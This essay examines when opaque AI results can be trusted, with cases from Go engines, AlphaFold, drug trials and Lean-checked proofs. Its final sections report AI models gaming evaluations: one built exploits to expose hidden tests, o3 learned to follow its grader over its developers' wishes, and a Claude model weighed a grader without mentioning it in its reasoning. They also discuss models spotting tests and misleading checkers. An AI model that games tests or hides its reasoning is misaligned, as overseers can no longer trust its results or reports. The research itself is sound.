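Suppose a network predicts that a molecule will bind to a protein, and an explanation program highlights one part of the molecule as the reason. A chemist finds this convincing because that part would fit into the protein's pocket. But the network might have based its prediction on the molecule's size. The explanation matches what the chemist already believed about binding, but that isn't evidence of how the network made its prediction.

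Chess programs have the same problem. Schut and colleagues point out that a network can contain a concept without using it to choose a move. They also cite research showing that saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that seem to matter most, can produce explanations that are unfalsifiable or provably wrong. Another study they cite found that explanations based on human concepts can change with the examples used to define those concepts.

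You can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the output changes. Schut and colleagues pushed AlphaZero's internal numbers in the direction of a concept, and the network then solved chess problems on that theme better, so the concept did influence its moves. However, they ran this test on themes that people had already labelled, not on the new concepts they taught to the grandmasters. Similarly, David Wu's explanation of the cyclic attack on KataGo became more credible when breaking the ring of stones made the error disappear.

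The chemist could remove the highlighted part of the molecule and run the network again. If the prediction stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong. If it changes, the explanation has passed one test, but the altered molecule may be so unlike the training data that the new prediction is unreliable. Changing several parts in turn, including some that the explanation calls unimportant, would be a fairer test.

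An explanation can also accurately describe a bad reason for a prediction. Suppose a network predicts that a molecule will bind strongly because the network has memorized a similar one. An explanation that identifies this is correct, but the molecule may or may not bind, so a chemist still has to make it and measure its binding.

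## Can a result count as knowledge if nobody can say how it was reached?

Suppose a model predicts that a new molecule will bind to a protein, and a chemist believes the prediction before anyone has tested it. If the molecule does bind, the belief was true, but a lucky guess can also be true. To count as knowledge, a belief also needs justification, meaning an adequate basis for holding it. Philosophers disagree about whether an opaque model can provide that basis and whether it has to provide it.

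### Suggesting a claim and justifying it

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with a claim, from the context of justification, in which people work out whether to accept it. Duede uses this distinction to argue that opacity is often harmless:

1. How someone came up with a claim is not part of the evidence for it.
2. Scientists can use a model's output only to decide which claim to investigate, then support the claim with evidence that does not depend on the model.
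3. When they do this, the model's opacity does not weaken their evidence.

One of Duede's examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected with its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Three geometric quantities mattered most to its predictions. The mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture, found counterexamples, and then corrected the conjecture and proved it. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so anyone who can follow it can know the theorem without trusting the network.

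In another example, where no proof is available, a network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with a score of 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three quantities related to stress in the ground explained nearly all the variation in the predictions, although none was among the network's inputs. Duede argues that only the revised theory needs justification, and that its fit with physics and its own success at prediction justify it.

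Any proof that the drug candidate rentosertib works will come from its trials, which don't depend on the AI model that generated the molecule.

But a claim's origin can affect how much evidence it needs. Given the same trial result, a drug is more likely to work if it came from a source whose earlier suggestions mostly worked. Regulators can take this into account without seeing inside a model, but they need its record, including the failures, and for AI-designed drugs that record is still short.

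AlphaGo's move 37 is harder to fit into Duede's argument, because AlphaGo played it immediately, based on its own evaluation. The program's search tests the moves its policy network suggests, but only with crude playouts and a value network that is just as opaque. During the game, a spectator's only reason to believe that move 37 was good was AlphaGo's record. KataGo's later analysis gave people a more independent reason.

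Duede accepts that opacity becomes a problem when people treat a model's output as a finding in its own right or base a high-stakes decision on it. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, thinks this happens too often for the distinction between these uses and others to resolve much. GenCast, an AI weather model, already supplies forecasts that help skiers decide whether conditions are suitable. They could check a forecast by waiting for the weather, but by then it would be too late to use it. If acting on the forecast beforehand is reasonable, the forecast must already have some justification.

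### Is a good record enough?

According to reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people can be justified in trusting an opaque program if its results are usually correct, even if nobody can follow its steps.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed a version for computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for a person to check. They call it computational reliabilism. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation produces trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to have reasons for thinking that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek do require this, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

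- **Verification and validation.** Researchers check that the program carries out the intended mathematics correctly and compare its results with measurements.
- **Robustness.** They see whether models built in different ways agree.
- **History.** They consider how well the same techniques have worked before, including where they failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** People who know the subject judge the assumptions and say what range of results they would expect.

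Researchers compared two very different simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. Both predicted nearly the same peak time, but one predicted that the share of people affected would be 5 to 10% higher. That is a reason to trust the predicted timing more than the predicted size.

Go programs show how these sources can mislead. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all misjudged large rings of stones, so comparing them would have made the mistake look like a well-supported judgement. Agreement is good evidence only if the models are unlikely to share the same error, and these programs had learned in much the same way. Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself, also misled professionals when they first took move 37 for a mistake. Experts are least able to judge an output when it goes beyond what they know, which is also when it could be most valuable.

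Whether someone is justified in believing that an AI-designed drug works depends on when they form the belief. Before phase 2, a person who believes it because a model proposed the drug is relying on a process that fails more often than it succeeds. Reliabilists should call this belief unjustified because of the process's track record, not its opacity. After a large randomised trial, the belief comes from the trial, which is a much more reliable process.

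*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends computational reliabilism to algorithms in general. This makes an old objection, the generality problem, more pressing. A process is reliable only over some range of cases, so whether it counts as reliable depends on how we describe it. In 2021 a player might have believed that a large ring of stones was safe because KataGo rated the position as winning. We could describe the process behind this belief as "KataGo evaluating a Go position", which is reliable in ordinary games, or as "KataGo evaluating a large ring under attack", which is unreliable. Both descriptions are accurate, so reliabilists need a reason to choose between them.

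A sensible reply is to limit the belief to the range in which the method was tested. The player can justifiably believe that KataGo is usually right about positions that come up in ordinary games. But to apply this belief to a new position, the player has to recognise whether the position is ordinary. People can often make the equivalent judgement about a drug, because a trial report describes the range in which it was tested. A network's weak spots, however, may follow a pattern that nobody has thought to look for. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good record in one field can become unreliable in a completely different one, but a ring of stones on a Go board looks like part of the same field.

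Mathematicians have a further reason to want more than a track record. Duede and Davey discuss the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If the genius has always been right, other people have good grounds to believe the next theorem, but Duede and Davey don't think those grounds amount to mathematical knowledge. That standard suits mathematics, where proof is possible, but it would be far too strict for medicine, where even the best trial supports its conclusion only by induction from the patients who took part.

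#### Anticipating errors

Rathkopf accepts that past success alone is a weak basis for trust, but argues that scientists usually have more than that. His example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. AlphaFold 3, the latest version he discusses, can produce a plausible structure for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. Such errors, called hallucinations, are most dangerous when they would change a scientist's conclusions and nobody can tell where they are likely to occur.

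AlphaFold's developers reduced this danger in two ways. During training, they penalised structures that break known rules of chemistry, for instance by placing atoms too close together. They also trained part of the network to estimate how accurate each part of a prediction is, so biologists can use the high-scoring parts and treat the rest with caution. Biologists don't need to understand the network to use these scores, but they do need experiments showing that high scores usually go with accurate structures.

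GenCast's users get a similar warning by running the model many times with different random choices. If the forecasts differ widely, users should trust them less. In tests, the spread of the forecasts closely matched the size of the actual errors.

These are better grounds than a success rate alone, but they too are reliable only for some cases. A warning score helps only if it works on the kinds of cases where the model fails. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often gave almost no warning of the cyclic attack, because whatever caused the misjudgement also affected the estimate.

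Another proposed safeguard is to discard any output that differs too much from the training data. On simple artificial data, this removed 95% of hallucinations while keeping most good outputs. Rathkopf objects that in science it would also remove many real discoveries. A similar filter in AlphaGo that rejected moves human players almost never make would have rejected move 37.

### Accuracy or explanation?

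In medicine, people have disagreed about whether doctors should use an accurate AI system that cannot explain its recommendations. The argument for putting accuracy first is roughly this:

1. Theories about why treatments work are often incomplete or wrong.
2. Careful tests of whether treatments work are more dependable than those theories.
3. Doctors are therefore right to use a well-tested treatment even if nobody understands how it works.
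4. They should judge AI systems in the same way, and prefer an accurate opaque system to a less accurate one that people can understand.

Many examples show that theories can mislead. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than later operations, because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. They developed cancer more often than the control group, and more of them died.

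However, these examples concern how an output works, while an opaque diagnostic system raises a question about how the model reached its output. The examples justify approving rentosertib without being sure that it works through TNIK, but they don't show that doctors should follow a program whose reasoning nobody can check. A diagnostic model also produces a new output for each patient, whereas every patient in a drug trial receives the same molecule that doctors will later prescribe.

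Doctors' own judgement is a closer comparison. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial, the doctor has to decide how far the trial's results apply, and often can't say exactly how they weighed the factors. Another doctor with the same information might decide differently. Medicine already relies on such judgements, and a program's accuracy is easier to measure than a doctor's. But people can ask a doctor which facts mattered and point out one the doctor overlooked.

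#### The case for transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel argues that scientists may need access to a program's workings to explain what they are studying, and that access also helps them detect artifacts, which are results produced by a fault in the system. She separates three kinds of transparency: knowing which algorithm a program follows, knowing how its code carries out the algorithm, and knowing what happened during a particular run.

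A person can have one kind of knowledge about how a result was reached without the others. Fan Hui could look up how AlphaGo's choice changed just before move 37, but this knowledge of a particular run did not reveal the rules the value network used to judge the position.

Creel's example of particle physics shows a limit of checking outcomes. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register about 600 million collisions a second, and computers keep only about 100. Physicists have considered using neural networks to choose which ones. They could study the collisions that a network kept, but if it systematically threw away something important, they might never find out. Drug searches have a milder form of this problem, because researchers test the molecules that a model proposes and seldom learn whether one it ranked low would have been better.

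A system can also be accurate for a reason that makes it dangerous to use. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home might have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

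Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records would show the same pattern. A trial in which the network decided who received intensive care could have exposed it, but some patients might have died. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and correct it.

Cynthia Rudin, another computer scientist, argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, instead of building an opaque model and trying to explain it afterwards. An interpretable model might be a short list of rules or a score that a doctor can add up by hand. Rudin thinks such models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Where that is true, there is little reason to use an opaque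 model.

A less accurate model can be better for patients if doctors make better use of it. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases. An opaque model is right in 95%, but doctors follow it only half the time, so they are right in 87.5% of cases. An interpretable model is right in 92%, and doctors follow it nine times out of ten, which brings them to 90.8%. This assumes that they don't know when to ignore the model. A trial should test whether real doctors behave like this, and it should measure what happens to patients as well as the model's accuracy.

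These arguments are strongest for systems that make many separate decisions about people. They are weaker for Go, because nobody has written a program that plays at AlphaGo's level using rules a person could read. They also matter less for a model that designs drugs. An interpretable model might propose better molecules, but researchers would still have to test them in the same trials.

### The AlphaFold trilemma

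AlphaFold is a harder case than a drug, because scientists use many of its predictions without testing them individually. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. In 2020, the main public archive held about 170,000 structures, most of them from experiments.

Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, sets out three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true:

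1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

Scientists have no general theory for deriving a protein's shape from its sequence. If AlphaFold uses a general principle to do this, no human knows what it is. Its untested predictions can therefore count as knowledge only if knowledge doesn't require a known principle, or if science can "know" a principle that no person knows.

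Zakharova chooses the second option and gives up the claim that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. She argues that AlphaFold's predictions are knowledge because scientists use them as they use measured structures. She also uses a lottery to argue that a supporting principle is needed. Someone who holds one of a million tickets knows that it will very probably lose, but doesn't know that it will lose. Similarly, a high success rate doesn't let anyone know that the next prediction is right. By contrast, people know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the theory behind the prediction.

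Zakharova draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird to explain how science could know something that no scientist knows. In Bird's account, scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise. It must be capable of being true or false, come from a system that filters out errors, and be available for further work. A result in a library can meet these conditions even if nobody currently remembers it. But people can't read the principle in AlphaFold as they can read a library book. Zakharova replies that access matters only because it has usually been how knowledge gets used.

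The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AlphaFold contains a real principle of protein folding. Zakharova deliberately sets aside the possibility that it relies on shortcuts instead. Some networks that predict how molecules bind to proteins depend heavily on memorised examples, so a high success rate is not enough to show that AlphaFold contains such a principle. If it relies on shortcuts, its untested predictions are not knowledge by Zakharova's own standard, however accurate they are.

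It seems better to relax the demand for a known principle, so that a prediction could also count as knowledge if it came from enough data by methods that filter out errors. Zakharova considers this option but rejects it because it would only restate that AlphaFold is reliable. For most purposes, though, scientists only need to know that it is reliable and have a way to tell which predictions to trust. AlphaFold's confidence scores also make its predictions unlike lottery tickets, which all have the same chance of winning. The comparison still partly holds, because a few of the high-scoring predictions will be wrong, and scientists can't tell which from the scores.

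#### Why drugs are an easier case

The lottery argument is much weaker against a drug trial. Regulators need to know a general fact, for example that a drug slows the loss of lung capacity on average in a certain group of patients. Zakharova accepts that such a fact can be scientific knowledge without a known mechanism. Doctors can prescribe the drug without knowing that it will help the next patient.

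Each structure AlphaFold predicts is a separate claim about a different protein, so tests on other proteins support it only indirectly. If just 1% of 200 million predictions were seriously wrong, the collection would contain 2 million bad structures. A move by AlphaGo is similar, because the position may never have come up before and only the program's general record supports the move.

How much this matters depends on what scientists do next. In one of Zakharova's examples, drug researchers used an untested AlphaFold structure to design molecules, then tested the molecules in the laboratory. If the structure was badly wrong, the molecules would probably fail to bind, and the researchers would lose some time and money. Here the prediction only suggests what to try, as in Duede's argument. A biologist who publishes a conclusion about a protein's function based on its predicted shape takes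 a greater risk, because there may be no later test to reveal a mistake.

#### Recent replies

Tech Policy Press' *The Silicon Illusion* objects to Zakharova's conclusion because scientists could never check more than a tiny fraction of AlphaFold's predictions. Isolating a single protein and measuring its structure can take years. This is a good reason not to call every prediction knowledge, but checking a random sample of a few hundred would give a useful estimate of the error rate. The more serious problem is that a random sample is hard to get, because some proteins are much harder to isolate than others. AlphaFold's accuracy on the proteins that people manage to measure may not carry over to the rest.

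Other philosophers have asked who is responsible for an opaque result. Scientists often rely on colleagues' work that they can't check, and Koskinen (2023) argues that this depends on trust between people who can be held to account. An AI program can't be held to account, and perhaps nobody understands everything it has learned, so reliance on it is "blind". *Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample and concludes that relying on AI raises no new problem of this kind.

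It is fairly clear who is responsible for the evidence behind a drug. The company's scientists, the trial investigators and the regulators each have to defend their part of it, and none of them has to vouch for how the generative model works internally. When an AlphaFold structure is untested, the developers can answer for the program's general accuracy, but nobody has examined that particular protein.

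Song (2026) argues that AlphaFold's reliability comes from its predictions' connections to other scientific work and to the communities that use them, and not merely from their match with the outside world. Rathkopf holds a similar view, and it fairly describes how scientists find and correct many errors. But wide use is not always enough to expose a flaw, since years of ordinary play with KataGo did not reveal how serious its weakness with rings was.

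## Which other AI results can be checked by outcome?

Checking an AI result by its outcome works well under five conditions. Success must be clearly defined, the outcome must arrive before people have to rely on the result, and failures must be survivable. The AI system must also not have shaped the test, and the test must cover the situations in which the result will be used. Go meets most of these conditions, while drug trials meet most of them only partly.

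| Condition | Go | Drug trials |
|---|---|---|
| A clear criterion | Met: the rules decide who won | Partly met: investigators fix the endpoint beforehand, but it is often a surrogate |
| An outcome in time | Met: a game takes minutes or hours | Partly met: a trial takes a year or more and can still miss slower harm |
| Survivable failures | Met: a lost game hurts nobody | Partly met: a bad drug can injure volunteers, though small first doses limit the danger |
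| A test the system did not shape | Met in matches against people, but not in self-play, where the program is its own opponent | Mostly met: the model that designed the molecule has no part in the trial, but the company proposes the doses, endpoint and patients |
| A range that covers the use | Met for ordinary games, but not against an adversary | Partly met: trials leave out many people who later take the drug |

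Whether a result meets the conditions also depends on how people use it. KataGo's record is good enough to justify using the program to study ordinary games, but not to justify betting on it against a stranger who may know the ring attack.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a stronger kind of check. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write out a theorem and its proof in full. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from basic axioms. This is not strictly an outcome check, because the kernel examines the proof itself rather than the results of using it. But it also works for opaque models, since nobody needs to know how the model found the proof.

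A proof also covers every case, whereas checking a claim for the first billion whole numbers can't rule out that it fails for the next one.

The same method works for some software. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a library for compressing files, into Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns exactly the original. Testing could not establish this, because even a 100-byte file has about 10^241 possible contents. But a program that left every file unchanged would also meet this condition, so the proof does not show that the files get smaller.

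#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena Project, a mathematician's blog about Lean. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean code. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

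The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many of the remaining manuscripts are wrong, because nobody could have read them all carefully in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). He is concerned about the manuscripts that Lean has not checked.

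Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. This would help readers of the unchecked manuscripts judge how often the model goes wrong and account for the selection of its most convincing attempts. Readers don't need to make that adjustment for a machine-checked proof, because it is valid however many attempts failed before it.

#### Does the theorem mean what people think?

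The kernel does not check whether a theorem is the one that people wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena Project gives a two-line version that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required a to be both larger and smaller than b, no numbers would meet the condition, and the theorem would be true but worthless.

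A Lean expert can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement, but some statements are very long because they rely on definitions that Lean's main library doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the list's exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong entry would probably have made the theorem false.

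Lean code can also prove less than readers assume. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Lean has therefore not checked the main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it had.

In another case, the dispute is about OpenAI's description of its own result. In October the company announced a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and called this part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the Lean code proves a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes this form unless further results accompany it. The post disputes what people may conclude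 from the proof, but not the proof itself.

#### A correct proof with a wrong explanation

OpenAI published a written proof, along with a Lean version, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows a different gap, between the written proof and the Lean version. At one point, for example, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five.

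The theorem is proved, because the Lean proof is complete. But the Lean proof doesn't show that every step in the written version is right. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with a much simpler problem, to show that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 that expression equals −1, while p(0) is 1. The chatbot silently used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have believed the original argument.

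Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn why a theorem is true, so they still have to check the written explanation. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

#### Can the checker be wrong?

The kernel is software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of code that exploited a bug to make Lean accept a bogus proof. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

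People can guard against such bugs by running a proof through several kernels written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Separately written programs can still share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 versions of one program. But a false proof would pass every kernel only if they all shared a flaw, and a kernel is small enough for people to examine closely.

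The longest proofs can realistically be checked only by computer. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that takes up about 17 million lines of Lean. No person could read it all, but the organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and announced its "full confidence" the next day.

### Results that fail the conditions

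Suppose a government asks an AI system how to reform its schools so that today's pupils will earn more at age 50. The result won't be known for about 40 years. By then, newer systems will have replaced the one that gave the advice, so its success or failure will reveal little about whether to trust them. If every school adopts the reform, there will also be no comparison group to show what pupils would have earned without it.

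The government could try the reform in randomly chosen schools and compare exam results after two years. That would be an outcome check, but exam results are a surrogate endpoint. The trial would show whether the reform raises earnings only if better exam results lead to higher earnings. A reader commenting on a post by the researcher John Wentworth lists inventions, such as zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, that seemed good until people had built and sold them. The faults in some of them took decades to appear.

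A claim that a more capable AI system is safe is harder still to check by outcome. "Safe" has no agreed definition as precise as winning a game. If the system is dangerous, people may be unable to recover from its first clear failure. Unlike a molecule, the system may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Developers test a system under supervision and with limited powers, but the claim is about what it will do with less supervision and more power, so the tests don't cover the uses that matter most.

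### Is checking easier than producing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people cannot solve this problem by examining an AI's proposals before acting on them. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People would want a very powerful AI for problems that they can't solve themselves, so its plans will depend on facts and options they do not know about.
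2. A plan's effects pass through the whole complicated world, so nobody can tell by reading it whether they will be good.
3. Trying the plan out is no substitute if a failure could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.
4. An AI that understands its situation can choose outputs that mislead the people checking them.

Yudkowsky concludes that a plan people could fully check in advance would not be powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI.

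Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. Christiano argues that checking a solution is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He also thinks it very unlikely that a single failure of an extraordinarily powerful system would come without warning, because people will have had weaker systems to learn from first.

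Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, gives an example in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but if an AI points to a line and names an input that makes it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. This is a good way to catch errors, but like the attacks on KataGo, it can't show that none are left.

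Wentworth (2024), in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, doubts that checking is usually easy and uses ordinary household goods as evidence. Wentworth expects that if you researched a random object in your home, such as the chair or the fridge, you would usually find that it makes your life worse in some way you hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen can give someone a sore neck hours later, and they may not connect the two. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth thinks people who delegate safety research to AI would get work with similar hidden faults, because they don't know what to look for.

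Wentworth also objects to a common argument from computer science, which cites puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. Researchers put these puzzles in their own class because they are easy to check, so these examples don't show that checking is easy in general. Choosing the best fridge for your long-term interests is not in that class. Even a formal proof that one fridge is best would not help, because you would still have to know whether its assumptions described your interests correctly. Mathematicians face a much milder form of this difficulty with Lean statements.

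Checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Writing one is easier because programmers can choose methods they understand, whereas a general checker must handle any program. People can get around this by checking only the output in front of them, and by rejecting anything too complicated or requiring a proof with it. That works where they can state exactly what they want, as they can for a compression program, but nobody can yet write down what it means for an AI system to be safe.

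Some commenters thought the household examples missed the point, because a buyer can benefit from a fridge with hidden faults, and noticing its faults is still easier than building a better one. That is a fair defence of Christiano's claim that checking is easier than producing. But Wentworth replies that a single property can block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. Both could be right, because checking a safety proposal might take a tenth of the effort of inventing it and still be more than anyone can manage. Christiano's claim is therefore a good reason to expect AI to speed up research, but a much weaker reason to trust a result when one undetected fault would be fatal.

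### When training corrupts the check

An outcome check can become less reliable when developers use it to train the system. Suppose a test accepts every correct program and 1% of incorrect ones. A model that writes correct programs for 500 of 1,000 tasks will pass on 505, and 99% of those passes will be correct. Now suppose training rewards every pass, and the model learns a trick that gets any program through the test. If it uses the trick whenever it can't solve a task, its passes will rise from 505 to 1,000, but it will still solve only 500 tasks.

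AlphaGo avoided this problem when it trained on game results, because winning was exactly what its builders wanted. But even in Go, the scoring rules can differ from what people mean by a win. The first adversary to beat KataGo won under computer rules that counted the adversary's hopeless stones as alive.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that the evaluation group METR documented. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave the model tasks and scored its work with hidden tests. The model built exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about those tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In such a case, a high score shows that the model got past the tests, not that it did the tasks as intended.

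#### Does the model follow its developers or its grader?

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a less visible problem. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

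The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

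| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had followed the leadership, the two percentages would have been reversed. The difference between the copies grew from 16 points early in training to 78 points late.

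Describing the grader's preferences in the instructions would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognise this as a test. In one example, a model treated the stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please a known party, such as users or the grader. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified that party each time.

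The versions of o3 in the study had received no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model behaves. The study also covered only coding environments. The early version broke its promise less often with either set of documents than with none, perhaps because both sets brought honesty to mind, but that can't easily explain why the gap between the two copies grew so much during training.

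These results weaken safety tests as evidence. Suppose a model that shares its developers' aims and a model that only follows the grader would each pass a test 99% of the time. Passing then gives no reason to think a model is one kind rather than the other, and neither does passing 1,000 similar tests. A test is useful only if the two models would behave differently on it.

### Judging the steps as well as the outcome

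One proposed remedy is to judge how a model reaches its answer as well as whether the answer is right. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made an early comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a language model to solve school-level maths problems in written steps. Some versions learned only from whether the final answer was right, while others learned from worked solutions by people or from human judgements of each step.

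In several versions, a second model, called a reward model, scored the solutions. People then checked the steps of solutions with correct final answers for mistakes.

| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, with a reward model choosing among solutions | 16.6% | 12.4% |
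| Scores from a reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| People's worked solutions, then a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a reward model, a model trained on final answers got almost as many answers right as one trained on people's solutions. But about a fifth of its right answers came from faulty reasoning, which checking only the answers would have missed. Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers also greatly reduced these errors. Its scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with whether the final answer was right. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their set of problems.

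The differences in faulty steps are also uncertain. Raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if only mistakes found by both raters counted, and rise to 22.8% if mistakes found by either rater counted. The same range for the 3.8% is 0.5% to 7.1%, so the two ranges overlap.

Judging steps later improved the answers to harder problems too. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used reward models to choose among many solutions to competition problems. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers.

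People can judge the steps an AI system takes only if they understand them. If professionals had scored each of AlphaGo's moves during training, they would probably have given move 37 a low score. Judging steps therefore suits problems where people know what good reasoning looks like, but it may hold a system back on problems where it could find something new.

The written steps may also leave out what actually influenced the answer. Højmark and colleagues describe evidence of this from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. If developers reward steps that look right, a model can also learn to write steps that the judge will approve even if they are wrong, just as it can with answers.

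Machine-checked proofs avoid much of this difficulty, because everything that makes the theorem true is in the steps that the kernel checks. A model trained to write proofs that pass Lean's checks could still learn to exploit a bug like the one Trail of Bits found. Checking the finished proof with a separate kernel not used in training would make such an exploit much less likely to succeed.
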